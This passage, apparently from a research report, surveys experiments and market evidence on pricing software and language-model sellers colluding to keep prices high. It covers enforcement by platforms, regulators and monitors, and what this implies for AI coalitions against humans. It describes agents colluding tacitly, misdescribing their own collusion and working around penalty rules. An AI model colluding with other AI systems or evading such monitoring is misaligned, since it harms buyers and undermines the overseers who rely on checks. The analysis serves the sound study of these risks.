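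Such sentences in an agent's written plans modestly influence the price it sets. To test this, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 0.04, or 5 per cent of the monopoly margin. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. Because the researchers erased the other notes in both cases, the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

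It is less clear that undercutting would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated that when a rival's price was ten cents lower, an agent's price in the next round was about one cent lower with the profit wording and about a fifth of a cent lower with the sales wording. They interpret this pattern as reward and punishment, and its direction fits that interpretation.

Its size fits less well. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.70. If the estimates for the profit wording held for a lasting cut, the rival would eventually come down only to about 1.78. Under the demand formula, the seller that cut its price would then earn about 0.345 a round instead of 0.327. The estimates are imprecise, and a large cut might provoke a harsher response than the small price changes in the data did. Taken at face value, though, the estimates imply that the agents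 were avoiding a price war even though their rivals would barely have lowered their prices in response to a cut.

The models may have learned this caution from their training text. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in the training produces it, and that academic papers and court documents about price-fixing may contribute. If the models keep prices high because business writing warns against price wars, the habit is specific to pricing, and there is no particular reason to expect it in other dealings between AI systems.

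The plans also need careful reading, because a model that writes about collusion knows the idea but may be wrong about whether it is colluding. Lee, who ran four makers' models in the four-seller market, found words such as "collude" or "collusion" in between a fifth and a third of the notes that three of the models wrote, but the words did not track the outcome. DeepSeek's model described the outcome as tacit collusion whether prices had settled high or near the competitive level. In four runs, Google's Gemini model stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and described this in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although the price was so far above the monopoly price that each firm made less than half the competitive profit.

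Models' denials are also unreliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into colluding with other sellers, it said no. This denial is weak evidence of concealment, because a model in an ordinary chat has no record of how other copies of it have set prices.

### Unequal patience, unequal information

In all the main runs by Fish and colleagues, the two sellers were the same model with the same prompt. Keppo and colleagues made the sellers unequal in one respect at a time. Their sellers used a freely available, medium-sized DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run early if the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

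The prompt set a seller's patience with a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that should care only about the current round. To make information unequal, the experiment hid the rival's past prices from one seller.

The earlier condition for collusion already covers patience. To add information, let $\rho$ be the chance that a rival notices a price cut. As before, $D$ is the profit from undercutting, $C$ from colluding and $N$ from competing. A seller that cuts its price once gets $D$ now. In later rounds it gets $N$ if the rival noticed and $C$ if not. Colluding is at least as good when

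$$C\;\ge\;(1-\delta)D+\delta\,[\rho N+(1-\rho)C]$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{D-C}{(D-C)+\rho\,(C-N)}$$

If the rival notices every cut, $\rho$ is 1 and this is the earlier condition. In the two-seller market, the threshold at the monopoly price is then about 0.39. It rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the cuts and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. In theory, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 are patient enough to keep colluding unless the rival notices fewer than about one cut in thirty.

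The table gives the results. Keppo and colleagues measured every price rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, whatever the number of sellers. The last column instead shows where each average price falls between the competitive and monopoly prices for that number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 | Collusion index (price) |
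|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One without its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| A language model and an adapting Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

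Two short-sighted agents charged 1.47, the competitive price, so the models acted on the discount factor in their prompt. When only one agent was short-sighted, the price rise above that level shrank by more than half. Under a strict trigger strategy, the price would have fallen all the way to 1.47, because a seller with no interest in the future has no reason to avoid undercutting its rival.

Part of what remained was probably not cooperation. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. Under the demand formula, a seller that cares only about the current round does best at about 1.55 when its rival charges 1.65. One seller's high price therefore makes a fairly high price attractive to the other, even if the other ignores later rounds.

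Some collusion still remained. If both sellers charged 1.62, each would collect about half of the extra profit available at the monopoly price. Some changes in patience also affect prices much less. When Fish and colleagues used a prompt telling both agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68, and the agents even mentioned price wars more often. An agent with a vague preference for early profit still gives later profit plenty of weight, unlike one with a discount factor of 0, which gives it none.

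Hiding the rival's prices did more harm than the theory predicts. The disadvantaged seller could still see its own sales drop after a rival's cut, and the detection condition is easy to meet at 0.95. Perhaps these agents mainly followed the rival's price and used it only secondarily to catch cheating.

The pairing with a Q-learner is weaker evidence than it looks. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of program cannot interpret each other's signals, but the Q-learners in this experiment had at most 1,000 rounds, while those in the original simulations took 850,000 to settle. Prices were even lower with a Q-learner whose table was fixed, at only 2 per cent above the competitive level, much as in the rematching tests.

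The figures for three, four and five sellers need correcting, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. With the same demand settings, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The agents' prices were 46, 23 and 15 per cent above these levels. The three agents reached the exact monopoly price for a three-seller market. Prices among the five agents never settled, and the figure used for them is the lowest price any of them charged in the final round, so it may understate what buyers paid. Adding sellers weakened collusion in this experiment, but the price with five sellers was still some way above the competitive level.

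Differences in model size had little effect on the final price. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices took more than twice as long to settle as they did between two models of equal size, but ended up only slightly lower. The larger model held a high price and the smaller one followed it.

### Sellers from different makers

If a gap in ability does so little harm, a difference in maker might not do much either. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026) with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-4 Fast. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and each product's price depended on its total supply. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, each leaving one product to the other.

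Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 to 4 according to how far the firms divided the market beyond the competitive benchmark. When nothing discouraged collusion, the three same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and the three mixed pairs 3.22, with 15 runs for each pair. The difference is too small to suggest that mixing models helps collusion, but there is no sign that it hinders it. However, the market may have made agreement easy. According to Lee, the firms had unequal costs, which gives each firm an obvious product to concentrate on.

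Lee's four sellers had identical costs and nothing to divide, so they had to find a common price. He used models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek in 11 market compositions: each model alone, every pair of models with two firms per model, and all four together. He ran each composition 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. All the collusion indexes below use profit over the last 50 rounds.

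In the four single-model markets, Claude scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. GPT's score was negative because in most runs its sellers' prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, not because the sellers were competing. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Mixed market | Collusion index | Average of its single-model markets |
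|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a gap that chance could easily produce. Only the market with models from all four makers was significantly less collusive than its single-model counterparts. After correction for the seven mixtures tested, that result narrowly passes only one of Lee's two statistical tests.

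We cannot tell from Lee's results whether collusion failed among four makers because there were four of them or just because one was GPT, an erratic seller. The three mixed pairs without GPT average 0.66, slightly more than the 0.58 for the same three models on their own, while the three pairs with GPT average 0.07. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of 100 with it. The market with four makers always included GPT, and Lee did not test Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together without it.

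The erratic seller was GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, run at its minimum reasoning setting. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices. GPT-5.2 kept prices high in the study by Fish and colleagues, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market about as readily as the other models in the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The model's weakness probably disrupted Lee's markets, and a stronger model from the same company might not have disrupted them.

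### The seller that leads earns less

Gemini's effect on its partners shows how different models can arrive at a shared high price. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00, and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models nearly stopped changing them. Because Gemini started highest, its markets tended to settle at a high price when its partner also settled. Economists call this price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others price at or just below it.

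Firms that led on price earned less than firms that followed. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, the DeepSeek firms had an index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave their two sellers different prompts. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the profit wording charged more than its rival and earned less.

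Once prices had settled, undercutting rarely led to immediate retaliation. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time. The followers took little advantage of this, and the DeepSeek firms mostly stayed a few cents below the leader. At the average prices above, the demand formula implies that one DeepSeek firm could have raised its profit for a round by about 30 per cent by cutting its price to about 1.51, though a cut that large might have provoked more than the usual response. These high prices seem to have rested more on inertia than on deterrence, as in several of the simulations with simpler programs.

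### Which differences matter

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, while Lee and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that it usually survives a mixture of models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Keppo and colleagues varied sellers' patience and their access to rivals' prices, which gave the sellers different goals or information. The other experiments mixed models from different companies but gave every seller the same goal and information. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the model, they too found that collusion held.

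The number of sellers and the type of market explain some of the remaining differences between the results. With two firms, each has only one rival to adjust to, and in the market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues each also had an obvious product to specialise in. Four equal sellers have to converge on one price, and one seller that keeps changing its price can keep the other three changing theirs. Coordination could fail in more ways in Lee's markets, and when it did, the cause was the tendencies of a particular model.

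Sellers built on models from different companies therefore seem to collude more easily than people often assume, while differences in goals, patience or information seem to be a stronger obstacle. The evidence on goals is thin, because patience is the only part of the goal that these experiments varied strongly. The results bear directly on Drexler's argument that diversity among AI systems makes collusion harder. Buying models from several companies would probably do little by itself to prevent collusion. It looks more promising to give a system that checks other systems' work a different goal from theirs and information they cannot control.

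Lee tested only each company's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, and used only one prompt, although Fish and colleagues had shown how much the prompt matters. He expects his ranking of the models to become outdated quickly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used companies' smaller, faster models, and Keppo and colleagues based their main results on one model family. None of these researchers mixed the strongest models from different companies. Such models might recognise one another's intentions sooner, or might undercut a rival after noticing that it rarely retaliates.

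Even so, firms run by Gemini and Claude settled on stable prices without joint training, which the table-based programs could not do. They did so in all 20 of their shared runs, mostly within the first few dozen rounds.

But the models had a very simple coordination problem. Each was instructed to maximise profit, and a high shared price raised profits for all of them. To cooperate, a seller only had to name a price close to those the others had just named, and it could see whether the rest had done the same, or at least whether its own sales had held up. From its owner's point of view, a model that sets high prices in these conditions is doing its job well. Systems in a coalition against humans would have to act against their instructions and divide up tasks far less obvious than choosing a price.

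## Evidence from markets where pricing software is in use

In the experiments, researchers chose the sellers' software and could read everything it recorded. Firms in real markets seldom disclose which pricing program they use, and the programs' vendors are just as secretive. Studies of these markets can therefore show that prices rose more easily than they can show why.

### Petrol stations in Germany

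German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. It covers about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study, describes four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week with the sharpest break, and they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks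 fell within four weeks of each other. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is when the product seems to have arrived, judging by the software companies' advertising.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office often supports new technology across its network, regardless of any one station's circumstances. This method works only if the brands that backed the software did not change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

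The researchers revised their test for adoption between versions of the paper, which changed some of the results:

| | January 2021 version | Version accepted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | Three | Four |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margin after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all local rivals adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
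| Rise where only some adopted | None | None |

The margin is the pump price before tax minus the wholesale price. The number of adopters fell by a third between versions, but the results for local rivals hardly changed, so those results probably don't depend on exactly how the researchers identified adopters. In the 2021 version, prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank.

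Better forecasting does not explain this pattern well. Software that only predicted demand more accurately should also have helped stations with no local competitor, but the 2021 version found no significant change in their average margins. The rise in margins where all rivals adopted the software is also about as large as the effect that earlier research attributes to coordination among petrol stations.

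Reaction speed is a simpler explanation for this result than software cooperating with other software but not with people. A station gains from a price cut only until its rival responds, and software can respond within minutes. When two competing stations both use it, neither has much to gain from a cut. If only one does, that station can still profit by undercutting its slower rival.

### The year before margins rose

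According to the 2021 version, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. Over this period, the stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

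A strategy for sustaining high prices would require an immediate response to price cuts, though a station competing hard might match cuts too. Because margins also rose, collusion is the more likely explanation. This evidence does not establish whether the programs discovered the strategy themselves.

The table-based programs would have needed 97 years to learn to collude if they had set one price an hour. If the German software learned to collude, it must have used a much faster method or started with more knowledge. Clark and Ershov report that pricing software typically trains on past market data before it sets any prices, which would give it some of that knowledge.

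People could also have caused the delayed rise. A software company might have changed its default settings after seeing its customers' early results, or a brand might have told its stations to stop competing for the lowest price. Assad and colleagues found that software companies advertised avoiding price wars as a benefit of their products, so some companies may have designed their programs to do this from the start. Station owners probably had less direct influence, since one company said that 80 to 90 per cent of them didn't change the default operation.

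Even the identity of the software is in doubt. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a program from a2i Systems, a Danish company, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Its published method uses rivals' prices as an input without explicitly modelling how rivals behave, and the description does not mention experimenting with prices. In economic theory, a program that only adapts to past behaviour and picks the best price for the present cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, but the description does not make clear whether a2i's program plans further ahead.

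The price records also cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same company's software. Two independent programs that learned not to undercut each other would be a real-world example of what happened in the simulations, whereas one company setting prices for both stations would be closer to a shared adviser. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that separately built programs learned to cooperate.

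### Rules that draw rivals upward

Humans plainly devised some of the behaviour that raises prices online. Many sellers on sites such as Amazon use repricing tools, which change a seller's price automatically when its rivals change theirs. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that firms cut their prices by 16.93 per cent when they started using such tools, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. We would expect this from simple rules for beating the cheapest rival.

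The companies that make the tools responded by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle, and each uses a tool that undercuts the other by a cent, down to a minimum of $20. The price soon falls to $20. If one seller's tool then raises its price to $30 at a set time, the other tool raises its price to $29.99, and the undercutting starts again from there. Musolff found that resetting does get competitors to raise their prices.

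The second tool in this example follows the first tool's price increase without learning anything or recognising an invitation to cooperate. The plan came from the people who wrote the resetting rule. Someone who saw only the prices might think the two programs had discovered how to end a price war.

Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition policy, argues that pricing algorithms lower prices only briefly in real markets before prices rise. The German and online evidence is compatible with this, but whether algorithms raise or lower prices also seems to depend on how people shop. Zhao and Berman (2025) studied products on Amazon in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*. According to *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, an account by Knowledge at Wharton, from Berman's university,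 prices went above the competitive level where shoppers compared many products, but algorithms could benefit shoppers where they considered only a few. However, Zhao inferred the use of algorithms from how closely prices moved together, which can also happen because sellers face the same costs.

### High prices from unequal speed

Pricing software can keep prices up even when sellers are not cooperating. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) observe that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. Their data are prices of over-the-counter allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. In their model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even though every firm is competing.

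The two-seller market from the simulations, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925, shows how this can happen. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week, and the other responds within the hour with its most profitable price. The slow seller knows that its rival will partly follow any price cut, so a cut wins it fewer customers. It also loses fewer customers when it raises its price, because the fast seller will raise its own a little too.

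Under the demand formula, the slow seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast one then charges about 1.55. They earn 0.237 and 0.295 a round, compared with 0.223 each at the competitive price. The profit-based collusion index is about 0.38. Neither seller has punished the other or given up any profit to secure later cooperation.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, a 2022 law review article by MacKay and a co-author, treats high prices caused by unequal repricing speed as a separate kind of harm to consumers, because they can occur "even in the absence of collusion". Unequal speed does not explain the German result, where margins rose only when all the local rivals had the software. But because it can raise prices in other markets, moderately high prices in a market full of algorithms are poor evidence that the algorithms are cooperating. They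 are even weaker evidence that AI systems would cooperate in dealings where reacting faster than a competitor brings no comparable advantage.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Unlike the programs in the simulations, which tracked one another's public prices, RealPage's software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. This is one of the routes the CMA distinguishes from self-learning collusion.

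The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. According to the allegations described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used landlords' signed leases, renewal offers, rental applications and occupancy forecasts to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. The complaint also alleges that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

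According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew that the software's design would align the landlords' prices, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users. If the allegations are true, people arranged the coordination, as the poster sellers on Amazon did. The case is then evidence about what landlords do when offered a convenient way to stop competing, not about what AI systems do unprompted.

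RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina signed off on it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms restrict the data and change the software:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
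- Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must be the same in both directions.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. RealPage pays no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Judges have also approved government settlements with two of the landlords, Greystar (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

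Renters began filing their own lawsuits in 2022. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay renters $359.9 million, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The companies deny breaking the law. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the renters' case as settled, but Realtid reports that it continues against RealPage and the remaining defendants. The court order that Strupp quotes fits Realtid's account better, because it dismisses the claims only against the "Settling Defendants".

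### Owners on the colluding side

In all these markets, the people using the software stood to gain from high prices. Fisher points out that companies market pricing tools as a way to maximise revenue. A station owner whose margin has risen by almost 40 per cent has no reason to switch the program off, and a landlord who receives a higher recommended rent has little reason to ask how the software calculated it. We therefore can't infer anything from their failure to intervene about whether they could have stopped the software if they had wanted to.

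A coalition against humans would also harm the AI systems' owners, who normally control the systems' instructions, their training and the computers they run on. Drivers had no such control over a petrol station's software, and renters had to go to court.

An owner who has a reason to intervene must still notice the problem in time. The station owners who left the default settings alone may be typical of how companies will treat other AI systems, and systems that looked profitable could do a lot of harm before anyone examined them closely. This is a real concern, but the pricing cases are a poor guide to how serious it is, because the software was making the owners money. They might have looked much harder if it had been costing them money.

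None of these market studies reports a program that cooperated with a rival's program at its own owner's expense. A repricing tool that secretly gave up its owner's sales to help a competitor's tool, for example, would be much closer to a coalition against humans than a cartel that makes money for the owners.

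## What happens to collusion when someone resists it

In nearly all the experiments so far, the buyers are a formula and cannot resist high prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) states that new buyers replace the old ones each round in its simulated market, so no buyer remembers overpaying or waits for a better price. A few studies, including this one, add an opponent that works against high prices, such as a platform, a regulator, or a seller that won't go along with the other sellers.

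### A platform that steers buyers

Johnson and colleagues asked whether an online marketplace could break up collusion by choosing which sellers its buyers see. Their simpler rule shows each buyer only the few cheapest sellers. If the sellers are competing, this pushes prices down to cost, because a hidden seller sells nothing. Buyers lose some variety but are better off overall, as long as the platform hides no more than about 63 per cent of the products.

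The rule works less well against sellers that collude. Suppose the platform shows only one of four sellers and picks at random when prices are equal. Each colluding seller then earns a quarter of the monopoly profit on average. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole monopoly profit for one round and earns nothing in the price war that follows. The earlier condition for collusion gives a threshold of (1 − ¼)/(1 − 0), or 0.75. That is stricter than the 0.56 in Lee's four-seller market, but sellers whose software reprices every few minutes are far more patient than either threshold requires. If the collusion survives, buyers end up worse off than with no rule, because the fall in prices doesn't make up for the lost choice.

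The second rule interferes with punishment. A seller that cuts its price gets extra exposure in later rounds too, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This increases $N$, the profit a seller earns after cheating. If $N$ rises above the profit from colluding, $C$, then cheating is more profitable both immediately and later, and sellers won't keep the price high however patient they are.

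Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested both rules on Q-learning sellers. The simpler rule lowered prices but sometimes left buyers worse off. The other sometimes raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by more than 75 per cent. The version of the study published in 2023 also concludes that a platform may have to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally to stop the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profits.

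A platform can also learn its rule by trial and error. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) reports that learned rules did better than the ones Johnson and colleagues wrote by hand. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), as in most of this work, the platform commits to its rule before the sellers adapt to it. That order helps the platform, because the sellers treat the rule as fixed and don't try to outlast it or influence which rule the platform chooses next.

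### A seller that leaves

Resistance can also come from inside the group. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which $N$ sellers use AI agents and one of them then returns to setting its prices by hand. Prices run from 0 to 1. Supplying the product costs nothing and the cheapest seller takes the whole market, so the competitive price is close to 0. The agents' strategies start in equilibrium, meaning no seller could do noticeably better by changing its strategy alone.

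Collina and colleagues assume that the person who takes over follows a no-regret strategy, of the kind that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave one of their sellers. After $T$ rounds, seller $i$'s regret is

$$R(T)=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(p,\,p_{-i,t})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(p_{i,t},\,p_{-i,t})$$

Here $u_i$ is the seller's profit in a round, $p_{i,t}$ the price it charged and $p_{-i,t}$ the prices its rivals charged. The first sum is the most the seller could have earned by charging a single price throughout. A seller's strategy has no regret in the long run if $R(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero whatever its rivals do.

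This kind of seller compares its price with alternatives as if its rivals' prices would have stayed the same, so threats don't deter it. If everyone else charges 1, a price just below 1 would have earned more, so the seller starts to undercut them.

How far the market price then falls depends on what the other sellers had threatened. If they had threatened to drop their price to 0 for good, the market price collapses. But a milder threat is enough to deter ordinary sellers from cheating. Sharing the market at a price of 1 earns each seller $1/N$, so the punishment only has to keep a cheater from earning more than $1/N$. The others could respond by charging $1/N$, and the seller who left would then end up charging just below that.

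The threat that keeps the price highest uses chance. One rival picks its price at random, in such a way that the probability of its exceeding any level $p$ between $1/N$ and 1 is $1/(Np)$. The leaver then expects to earn $p\times 1/(Np)=1/N$ whichever price it picks, so leaving still brings no gain. A small adjustment makes a price just under 1 the leaver's best choice, and the market price is then in effect the rival's random price. Its average is

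$$\frac{1}{N}+\int_{1/N}^{1}\frac{dp}{Np}=\frac{\ln N+1}{N}$$

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100. If the seller who left was the lowest earner, no arrangement among the others can keep the price higher. In a group that shares its profits equally, every seller counts as the lowest earner.

For a "typical" seller, which Collina and colleagues define as one earning no more than the median, the bound has the same form up to a constant factor. They prove that the price is at most $(2\ln N+4)/N$, which is 0.86 with ten sellers and 0.13 with 100. The departure of one typical seller therefore reliably breaks collusion in large markets, but the bound is weak in a market of ten. If the seller with the highest profit leaves, the price can stay near 1, because the others may have been keeping their prices high for its benefit.

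If $M$ sellers leave the collusion, the market price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whoever they are and however large the market is. The bound is 0.74 for two leavers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. The price falls this fast because the leavers undercut one another.

These results assume that the agents fixed their strategies before anyone left. Collina and colleagues also consider agents that know who has left and settle into a new equilibrium. The price can then stay close to 1 with any number of sellers. In one arrangement, the remaining agents keep charging 1, threaten only each other and ignore the leaver, which charges just under 1 and makes every sale. The remaining agents earn nothing, so it is hard to see why their owners would accept this. However, a second arrangement, for four or more sellers, gives the remaining agents a combined share of the profit that does not shrink to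 zero as the market grows.

The reversal applies to a single leaver. The bound for $M$ leavers doesn't depend on what the other sellers do, so it also holds against agents that adapt. Once five sellers have left, the price stays below about 0.09 however the rest respond.

One seller that resists collusion can undermine it by supplying the whole market, but one AI system that refuses to join a coalition against humans leaves the others free to carry on without it. It would have to report or block them to do comparable damage. The difference between fixed and adapting agents is more relevant, because a group that can reorganise around a departure is much harder to disrupt than one held together by threats it must carry out.

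### A warning, damages and a new seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three kinds of resistance to collusion. He used Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and their two prompts, one stressing profit and the other sales, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. He ran each combination seven times, for 300 rounds each time, and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

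One intervention added to the prompt a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Another reduced the sellers' profits when prices stayed high. The third added a seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52, close to the two-seller competitive price of 1.47.

| Intervention | Collusion index (price), profit wording | Collusion index (price), sales wording | Runs above the competitive price, profit wording |
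|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random new seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

There was no collusion to break up under the sales wording, so only the profit wording tests what happens when someone resists it. As Garra acknowledges, seven runs of one model are too few to determine the size of each effect.

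The random seller had the largest effect, though part of it was ordinary competition. A third seller lowers the competitive price for the other two to about 1.39, and Garra measured the index from that level. The models' prices ended up below it, at 1.33 on average. A third seller does not always bring prices down, since three patient language models reached the full monopoly price in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Garra's random seller may have been effective because the models could not get it to join them in charging a high price.

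The damages are based on Harrington's model of cartels. As Garra summarises it, a fixed fine alone does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra's regulator keeps a running total, $X$, of how much each seller has overcharged, in which older overcharges count for less and less. It multiplies this total by a probability of detection, $\phi$, which rises when prices have been high for some time, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. At a steady monopoly price, $\phi$ is 0.66 and the deduction takes nearly half the profit, leaving each seller about 0.17 a round, less than the 0.22 it would earn by competing.

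Garra did not tell the models about this rule. They saw only their reduced profits, and they lowered their prices because high prices no longer earned them more. When he searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine", he found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

Sellers that knew the rule could have earned more. The formula implies that two sellers who kept their price at about 1.65 would each keep 0.27 a round after the deduction, a fifth more than by competing. Their collusion index would be about 0.4, compared with 0.08 for the models. Much of the regulator's success therefore came from the models' failure to find the most profitable price under the rule.

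### A written ban and enforced fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran an experiment in which two firms could collude by dividing two products between them. A ban without enforcement did little to prevent this. With no rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, the top grade on the researchers' scale. With a written ban in the prompt on colluding and dividing the market, 44 per cent did. When a program enforced the rules with penalties, under 6 per cent did.

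The enforcing program contained no language model. It checked the firms' public output for signs of coordination, such as each firm concentrating on one product. Offenders first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market for a few rounds. Firms could work their way back to good standing. Before every round, the agents read a notice of which kinds of behaviour the program was monitoring and whether they were under suspicion.

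Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition under which such a system should deter collusion:

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, $S$ is the cost of the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from one round of collusion. If colluding adds $100 in profit and is penalized half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200. A written ban with no enforcement leaves $p$ at zero.

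Instructions against collusion still reduce it in some experiments, but not reliably. Garra's warning more than halved the collusion index with the profit wording. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under the ban, and their average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. But Keppo and colleagues report that the same model did respond to prompts against collusion. The wording and the market differed between these studies, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

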